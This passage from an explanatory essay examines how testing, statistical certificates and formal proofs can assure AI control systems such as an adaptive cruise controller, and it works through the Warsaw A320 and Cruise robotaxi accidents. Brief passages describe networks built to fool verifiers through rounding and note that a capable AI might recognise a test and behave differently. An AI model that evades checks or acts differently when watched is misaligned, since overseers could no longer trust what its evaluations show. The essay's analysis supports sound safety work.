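Finally, someone has to notice each failure. A death is hard to miss, but a car can break its minimum gap without touching anything. If the testers take the gap from the car's own radar, and the radar misses a motorcycle, the log will record no violation. The test therefore needs a separate instrument to measure the gap. Unnoticed failures also affect comparisons with human drivers. Waymo cites an estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and it raises the human benchmark to allow for them. It makes no correction for serious injuries because it has no estimate to use.

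### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to remove the limit on mileage. Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. Engineers can also create fog, snow or a crash in a simulator without endangering anyone. But the results apply to real roads only as far as the simulator is accurate, and a simple inequality shows what this costs:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + q.

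Here q is the chance, per hour, that the simulator differs from reality in a way that changes the outcome. Running more simulations can reduce the uncertainty about the first term with very little effort, but to learn about q, the developer has to compare the simulator with real driving. Suppose the developer picks 3,000 hours of real driving at random, recreates them in the simulator and gets the right outcome every time. The 3/p rule then puts q below one in 1,000 per hour. Another 10 billion simulated miles wouldn't lower that bound, and showing that q is below one in a billion would take 3 billion real hours.

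q can be large even when the simulated images look realistic. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a photo-realistic image isn't necessarily a realistic one, and they want developers to argue rigorously that they have closed the gap between simulated and real data. For the cruise controller, the simulator's physics matters at least as much as its images. Better graphics wouldn't have exposed the faulty "brake" command in Prebet and colleagues' simulator.

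A simulator can be useful well before it is accurate enough to estimate a failure rate. A crash in simulation gives engineers a specific case to reproduce on a track, and it may expose a real fault even if the simulator is inaccurate in many other ways.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for the situations in which the system is most likely to fail, rather than sample ordinary driving. For instance, they can start with a near miss and repeatedly change the speeds and distances to make it worse. Engineers call this falsification. Bensalem and colleagues place it before formal verification in their development process, so that nobody tries to prove a property that a search can quickly show to be false.

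Sampling can miss unsafe decisions that a search finds. The small network passed all 1,000 of Prebet and colleagues' simulated runs before a search found some. Those clean runs support a crash rate below 0.3% for runs chosen in the same way. Both results can be correct, because the regions where the network decides unsafely may take up very little of the space from which the testers drew their runs.

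A search on its own gives no failure rate. If it finds ten crashes, a regulator still doesn't know whether drivers would meet those situations daily or once a century. Testers can recover a rate if they know how much they distorted the sample. For example, if they make the car ahead brake hard 1,000 times as often as it does in traffic, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. This method, importance sampling, needs far fewer runs, but any error in the assumed frequency of hard braking carries over into the estimated rate. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the search may have been poor.

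### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

With conventional software, testers also measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. This is a useful check on the guard because if no test reached the instruction that applies the brakes, coverage will be incomplete and the testers will know to add a test that reaches it.

A neural network has no such untouched branches, because it performs essentially the same calculations on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. One drive on an empty road could therefore give the cruise controller's network full coverage.

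Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of the network's units that respond strongly to at least one test. Bensalem and colleagues find these unconvincing as well, because a single unit usually has no clear meaning, unlike a line of code with its definite purpose, and because higher scores correlate only weakly with finding defects. The scores may help testers choose more varied inputs, but a regulator should give them almost no weight as evidence that a constraint holds.

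### Proposals for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making statistical testing a formal ground for approval. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl say this gives "a definitive, auditable upper bound on the system's true failure rate".

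Their sampling tool, RoMA, starts with one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly altered copies and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), or can be transformed to do so, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

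The first stage improves on deciding after the test what counts as good enough, because it requires the authority to state openly how much risk it accepts. An outside tester can repeat the second stage after each update without access to the network's parameters.

The claim of a definitive bound on the true failure rate is much weaker. The procedure starts only with pictures that the network gets right, so if the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in perfect conditions, the calculation leaves those misses out. Levy and Perl's emergency braking example also sets δ at one in a billion per operating hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed picture. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a camera taking ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour.

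The required sample is a further obstacle. The margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the formula gives

n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

A computer that assessed a billion pictures a second would need about 73 years. RoMA's bell curve doesn't avoid the problem. An event with a chance of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, while a few thousand samples seldom reach four. The estimate at six therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which no feasible sample can check that far out. Levy and Perl report that in one test on a language model, RoMA came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. An error of that size is small enough when the rate being estimated is several per cent, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. They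 present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave a full trial on a deployed system to future work.

An auditor could instead define the application domain statistically, by fixing a rule for drawing test cases from actual use. For the cruise controller, the rule might select random minutes of driving from a representative group of cars. The auditor would then test on cases the developer had never seen, including those the system gets wrong from the start. This gives a sound estimate for the domain as defined and is practical for moderate targets. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with at most one failure.

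The auditor also has to count every attempt. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a developer submits twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore have to disclose failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### What only testing can find

Testing runs the finished system, with its real brakes, wiring and delays, in surroundings that nobody had to describe in advance. For example, the F-16's load-factor overshoot was discovered in flight because the guard's model of the aircraft was too simple to predict it.

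Tests can also expose hazards that the specification leaves out. The cruise controller's specification covers only the gap to the vehicle ahead. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, and about half of them are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. There were 88 of these, against a human benchmark of 169, which is the smallest reduction for any crash type in its injury figures. The totals don't show how often the Waymo vehicle was the one hit from behind. If the cruise controller's road tests produced a similar pattern, the regulator would want to know how often its guard had braked too sharply for the driver behind. Testers can answer that only if they record every collision and near miss, including those in which the gap ahead stayed large enough.

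## What does a formal proof about an AI system establish?

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including ones nobody thought to test. For the cruise controller, it might show that the network always proposes braking when the gap is under 50 m and the car is travelling faster than 25 m/s. Testers could never try every combination of speed and distance in that range. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the network, so it applies to a real car only if the model matches that car's software, chip and brakes.

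### How to prove a property of a network

A neural network is a long formula. Most of its steps multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up, which is easy to analyse. The units between these steps make the analysis difficult. A common kind, the ReLU, outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two modes. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no solver could check them one by one.

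Bound propagation avoids the combinations by tracking ranges. Take a tiny network with inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

Suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 1. The differences x − y and y − x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. It allows both units to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because the two differences can't both be positive.

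Case splitting uses that fact. If x ≥ y, the right-hand unit is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x < y, the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

Modern tools can often avoid a split by keeping each bound as a linear expression in the inputs instead of a single number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for both units gives

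(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1,

because x and y cancel. In larger networks the terms seldom cancel so neatly. If the network also had a unit ReLU(x + y − 1), its output would still never exceed 1, but linear bounds alone would prove only 2.

| Method | Upper bound, two units | Upper bound, three units |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges only | 2 | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, split on x ≥ y | 1 | 1.5 |
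| Linear bounds, split on x ≥ y and on x + y ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solvers combine these methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The solver calculates bounds for the whole input set and stops if they are tight enough to prove the specification. Otherwise it splits on one unit, or cuts an input range in half, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops every part it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest. Most solvers also search for an input that breaks the specification. A run therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout leaves the question open.

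### Collision avoidance for drones

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a system that directs an unmanned aircraft's turns to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

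In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extended a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLUs and considered a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. They checked ten properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that a network shouldn't advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many of the properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few, and some runs took days.

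The same problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A regulator should ask for these two numbers separately, because a "settled" result can mean that the property fails.

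Even a full set of proofs would cover only single decisions. Suppose a network advised a left turn and a right turn in alternate seconds. It would never advise "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the property above while the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting positions could lead to one. When they found a possible path, they made the cells smaller until the path disappeared or the original networks also produced a collision.

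Bak and Tran found collisions. In one encounter that they list step by step, the networks advised a weak right turn while the distance fell from about 4,200 to 2,300 feet, and a strong right turn only after that. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favor the system, so they would have weakened a proof of safety but make the failure more convincing. The result concerns an early prototype and doesn't show that later versions are unsafe.

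For the cruise controller, Teuber, Prebet and their colleagues prove separately which accelerations are safe given the cars' motion, so a network verifier has to prove only that the network always chooses one of them. Another approach is to build the equations of motion into the network under analysis. The 2026 competition included 12 such cases, and the best tools settled all of them, six as true and six as false. Those networks had at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters, so we can infer little from this result about a controller that works from camera images.

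### What the tools can verify now

The competition has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 round ranked 13 tools on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

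| Networks | Parameters | Problems the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace's estimators of component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled all 18 problems about it, 15 of them in under half a minute each and the other three in more than 17 minutes each. Some of those problems let only a single pixel change, so most of the ReLUs probably stayed in one mode. Transformers contain other kinds of non-linear step besides the ReLU, and each kind needs its own bounds. Transformers are also the basis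 of today's large language models, which have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16.

The solve rates depend heavily on which problems the organisers included. The team that proposed the transformer problems had removed any that a simple method could prove or for which a search found a counterexample. A developer therefore can't conclude from "123 of 200" that a tool would settle about 60% of the questions about another transformer.

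### Two uses aimed at certification

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help assure machine learning in aircraft, in a project called ForMuLA. They tried the methods on a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical bearing has left. An estimate that is too high could keep a worn part in service. Collins Aerospace (2023) also wanted proofs to become an accepted way of meeting some key certification objectives, as they already can be for conventional aviation software.

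Collins has published three estimators of this kind for the competition. They read 400 to 800 sensor values from a period of flight, and are checked for properties an engineer would recognise. If a few readings change by 5% to 40%, the estimate should stay close to its old value. Readings that indicate more wear shouldn't lengthen the predicted life. When the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in an expected range. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 problems, and the property held in 45 of them and failed in 17.

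These properties are useful, but most of them concern only inputs near points that Collins picked from its test data, so their proofs don't cover the space between those points. An estimator that always answered "500 hours" would also pass the first two kinds of check, because it would be perfectly stable and would never lengthen the predicted life, but it would be useless to a mechanic.

Collins has therefore also worked on bounding a network's error over its whole input space. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière contrasts such bounds with statistical ones, which hold only at some level of confidence. The method divides the input space into cells and bounds the error in each. The largest of these bounds applies to the whole space.

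Suppose the cruise controller's network is meant to imitate a slower program that calculates the ideal acceleration. In one cell, covering gaps from 80 to 81 m and a narrow range of speeds, a verifier proves that the network's output lies between −0.3 and 0.1 m/s². The ideal value at the centre of the cell is −0.1, so the output is always within 0.2 of it. Engineers know that the ideal value elsewhere in the cell differs from the centre value by at most 0.05. The network's error anywhere in the cell is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 m/s². If this bound is too loose, the engineers can divide the cell again.

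This needs a reliable answer to compare the network with, and a limit on how fast that answer changes between known points. Both are available when the network imitates an existing program or table, but not for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible image. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 divisions per input, the cruise controller's three inputs give a million cells, and ACAS Xu's five give ten billion. Cutting each of 400 sensor readings in half would give 2⁴⁰⁰ cells, so a simple grid can't cover the life estimators.

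### Proofs about the code around the network

Proofs about ordinary code, such as the guard's, still hold after the model is retrained, but they used to take a great deal of work. The proof for the seL4 operating-system core took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

AI has sharply reduced the effort of writing formal proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, gives an average of about 1.5 million lines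 of proof per library, far more than any reviewer could read.

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that looks for bugs in software libraries by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 such programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorem assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. It doesn't establish that the libraries are correct, because it doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, and a library could return a wrong answer without violating it.

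The seL4 proof is much stronger in this respect, since it shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Comparing the two projects by cost alone therefore makes the newer one look better than it should. The drop in cost is still real, and it matters for guards. A guard of a few hundred lines is far less work to verify than any operating system, so its developers could reasonably aim for the stronger kind of theorem.

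### Reading the statement instead of the proof

A program can check a million lines of proof, so a reviewer doesn't need to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid step and it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. The reviewer should instead spend the time on the theorem and every definition it uses. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions.

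"Formally verified" can refer to very different theorems, as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains. A developer could use the phrase for the cruise controller's guard after proving any of these:

| What the developer proved | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The guard's program never crashes | It could let every dangerous command through |
| The gap rule keeps the cars apart in a model of their motion | The program could apply the rule incorrectly |
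| The source code applies the gap rule correctly | The compiler could introduce an error |
| The compiled code applies the gap rule correctly | The chip, the sensors or the brakes could differ from the model |

A regulator should ask for the exact theorem and a list of every assumption it depends on. Proof languages such as Lean and Rocq can print the unproved statements behind a theorem. From that list, a reviewer can quickly see whether the developer assumed a difficult step instead of proving it, but not whether the theorem states the right rule.

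If a proof is about the compiled code, a regulator doesn't have to trust the compiler. Anthropic and Theorem wrote proofs of this kind for RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports one about a complete Linux program on x86, a chip design that is harder to model but much more widely used. These proofs rely on a model of the chip instead of on the compiler, so a carmaker would need a model of the processor in its cars.

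### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, whereas most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 comes out as 1. A chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce a different output. The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors.

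In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that these errors can make a proof false. They found images that a verifier had only just accepted as safe against small changes, then found changes within the permitted range that made the network give the wrong answer. They also built networks whose weights caused another verifier to produce wrong results. In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

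Such attacks require someone to design the network or the input for the purpose, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny. An honest developer can allow for these errors with a margin. If the limit is 1 m/s², it is enough to prove that the network's output stays below 0.99 and that rounding changes it by less than 0.001. A regulator that relies on assurance from a supplier it doesn't fully trust needs more, because a hostile designer can make a small rounding difference trigger a large change in the output.

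In the 2026 competition, tools contradicted each other on at least one of 50 adaptive cruise control problems. The winner reported 34 properties as true, while two other tools each reported 17 as false. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property must have been reported as both true and false. None of the three tools received a penalty. The conflict may have come from a borderline case, because the rules accept a counterexample that falls short of breaking the limit by up to 0.0001 and do not count it against a tool that claims a proof. A difference this small hardly matters for a gap in metres if the specification already includes a margin.

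Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its counterexample output. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as true in about a second each, whereas the winner reported 123. ACT may have a much better method, or it may be wrong. The scores can't show which, because the proposers had removed the problems with known counterexamples.

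A tool may report that a property holds without trying to prove it. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones and can give this answer if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. A regulator who sees only the word "verified" in a log could mistake the result of a good search for a proof.

### Bugs in verified systems

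Conventional verified software has similar gaps. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results to users. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs caused a crash of the prover to be reported as a successful check.

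Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, and most of the failures occurred where verified code met the rest of the system. For the cruise controller, this suggests testing the code that carries radar readings into the guard and commands out of it at least as thoroughly as the guard itself. If that code confuses metres with feet, the guard will apply a correct rule to the wrong distance.

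### Independent checkers and exact arithmetic

A regulator can rely less on a complicated verifier by requiring a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the tiny network at the start, the proof would list the cases x ≥ y and x < y, with a short calculation for each. In the case x ≥ y, the output is x − y, and adding x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ 0 gives x − y ≤ 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the additions are right, which it can do with exact fractions. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases or whether it has bugs elsewhere.

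The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, although its organisers call this a longer-term goal. The proofs are needed more now that AI writes verifiers too. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in about two months, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded error. By the 3/p rule, that supports an error rate below about one in 1,000 on similar problems, and only if the organisers would have noticed every mistake. A checked proof would let a regulator accept a particular answer without estimating how often the tool is wrong.

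Proof checkers can also have bugs, but they are small enough for people to examine closely, and a regulator can run two that different teams wrote. Running both would not reveal that the proof concerns exact numbers while the car uses rounded ones. To cover the rounding, the theorem has to describe the arithmetic on the car's chip, including the order of the operations. Integer arithmetic makes this easier because integer sums are exact and come out the same in any order, as long as no number grows too large for the format. A developer can convert the network's weights to integers, prove the property for the converted network and install exactly that version. The conversion changes the weights slightly, so a proof about the original network wouldn't apply to the converted one.

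## What if the specification is wrong?

Suppose the developers of the cruise controller have proved that the guard's compiled code applies the gap rule, and two independent checkers have accepted the proof. Then it starts to rain. The rule assumes that the car can always brake at 4 m/s², but on the wet road its tyres deliver only 3 m/s². With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the gap that the formula requires rises from 83 m to

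15.4 + 31.5²/(2 × 3) − 56.3 ≈ 125 m.

The guard still enforces 83 m, because its program contains the number 4. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the following car hits it at about 57 km/h, even though the guard has done exactly what its developers wrote.

Rain usually weakens the braking of the car ahead too, but even if that car also loses a quarter of its braking, the required gap is still 106 m. The developers can't assume it will lose that much. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a snowy road on which the car ahead brakes in a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

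The proof doesn't expose the error, because the theorem covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s² and is still true of them. Road tests may not expose it either. If testers count a failure only when the gap falls below the rule's minimum, they will pass every wet mile driven with an 83 m gap. Testers who look for collisions could find the error, but only if the car ahead happens to brake very hard in the rain.

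The developers could put the worst possible braking into the formula, but the required gaps would be impractically long. Koopman and colleagues calculated them for two cars at 25 m/s. If the car ahead can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the follower needs a gap of 70 m if it can brake at 0.4 g and 338 m if it can brake at only 0.1 g. Few drivers would accept a 338 m gap on a dry summer day. The researchers therefore suggest dividing the operating domain into small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with ice patches", with separate limits and a separate proof for each. The car must then recognise which region it is in. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it will apply limits that were proved safe only for dry roads.

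### Kinds of error

A wrong number is the easiest error to explain and probably the easiest to correct. Other errors are in the form of the rule.

| Error | Example in the cruise controller |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The rule assumes braking of 4 m/s² on a road that allows only 3 |
| Missing case | The rule doesn't allow for a car ahead that slides backwards down an icy hill |
| Proxy for what matters | The rule asks for a gap of two seconds, when what matters is whether the car can stop |
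| Trivially satisfied rule | The rule applies only in "following mode", and the software leaves that mode whenever the gap becomes too short |
| Limit on one component | The guard stops the engine from speeding the car up, but the car gains speed by rolling downhill |

A trivially satisfied rule is a particular problem for a regulator because it is easier to prove. The developers can give a short proof that the car never breaks the rule in following mode. A limit on one component can also mislead. The ACAS Xu networks could satisfy a rule about each piece of advice and still lead an aircraft into a collision over several steps.

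### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. After landing, an A320 slows down with wheel brakes, engine thrust reversers and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in the air can cause a crash, so the software locked them until the aircraft was on the ground.

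The software had to infer that from sensors. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions. The spoilers would extend only if both main landing gear shock absorbers were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

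Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They approached about 20 knots faster than normal, which Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked to the right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 m along the runway, but the recorder didn't register the left gear on the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The software didn't release the spoilers and reversers until then, and the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and the other 68 people on board survived.

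The commission found that the aircraft had been serviceable. "Both shock absorbers compressed" was a proxy for "on the ground", and for nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground without meeting that condition. It travelled 755 m between the two touchdowns and, at the average deceleration it achieved, needed about 310 m more runway. Earlier braking might have kept it on the runway, although the wheels would have gripped less while the wings still carried much of the weight.

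The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also blamed design features that restricted the use of the brakes, and a manual that gave too little information about landing at higher speed. The pilots had no way to override the lock. The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensor readings.

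A proof that the spoilers never extended without the required signals would have held throughout this accident, but it would also hold for an aircraft whose spoilers never extended at all. The specification must also require the spoilers to extend within a stated time once the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected them. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Accepting one compressed leg would have released the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but it might also release them when an aircraft touches one wheel and bounces. A reviewer can ask the designers how long the lock could delay braking in the worst landing the aircraft might make, including one outside its approved limits.

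### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions but to stay where they were after some, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. In this case the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over.

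Cruise's design called for the car to stay still if the software recognised a person on the ground in front of it, so the misperception was one cause. But the rule was also at fault. The car had braked for an object it couldn't identify but treated as a possible person. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that after such an impact the car should at least have waited for its remote assistance centre before moving. Staff there connected within five seconds, while the car was already pulling over, and could see and hear that it had hit someone. If the rule had required their approval, the car would probably have stayed still despite its mistake about the impact.

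The pull-over rule had a sensible purpose, since a stationary car can block traffic and emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state the car was meant to reach, but Koopman points out that this state doesn't necessarily have the lowest risk. The rule used being out of traffic as a proxy for safety, which was a bad proxy when a person was under the car.

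External investigators reported no hardware or software failure, and Koopman treats the crash as a case of "functional insufficiency", a type of hazard covered by the car industry's SOTIF standard. Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the car would have stayed still with the update. The recall report doesn't make clear whether Cruise improved the detection or changed the rule, because the same subsystem did both jobs. A regulator would need to know which changed, since better detection of this kind of impact might not help with the next unusual one.

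Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test drivers would need to cover at least 10 million miles, on average, to see one.

### The dispute over proving safety in the world

The gap formula contains a very small model of the world, with two cars, one lane and fixed limits on braking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method to much more capable AI systems by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

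They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited are higher. Above those are models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics, an approach that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro advocated in 2023. Specifications have a similar scale. The gap rule, a handwritten rule for one limited property, would be in the middle, and a specification at the top would encode everything people might want in every situation.

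Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of very dangerous AI should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Tests can't provide enough of it, because conditions change after release, attackers look for inputs that the testers missed, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

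Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. To prove that an AI will never design a dangerous virus, the verifier needs a model that predicts which genetic sequences harm people. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so researchers would have to learn those facts from data.

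One reply is that a world model can allow a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and the verifier can check that the system is safe for all of them. The gap formula already does this by covering any braking by the driver ahead up to 8 m/s². This works because a simple limit covers the driver's dangerous choices and a longer gap protects against all of them. For a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, the possible behaviours include anything a user might do with an answer. If the model allows all of them, the only provably safe chatbot may be one that refuses to answer.

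A second reply is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If a controller makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability falls to 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and below 3% after 100 hours. The real system may do far better, because most errors in a model cause no harm, but the proof does not show that it will. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about one in 36 trillion. The developers would have to establish that number by comparing the model with reality. The same difficulty limits evidence from simulated miles.

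Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across millions of parameters in a form that no verifier could use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

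Writing the specification is a separate obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

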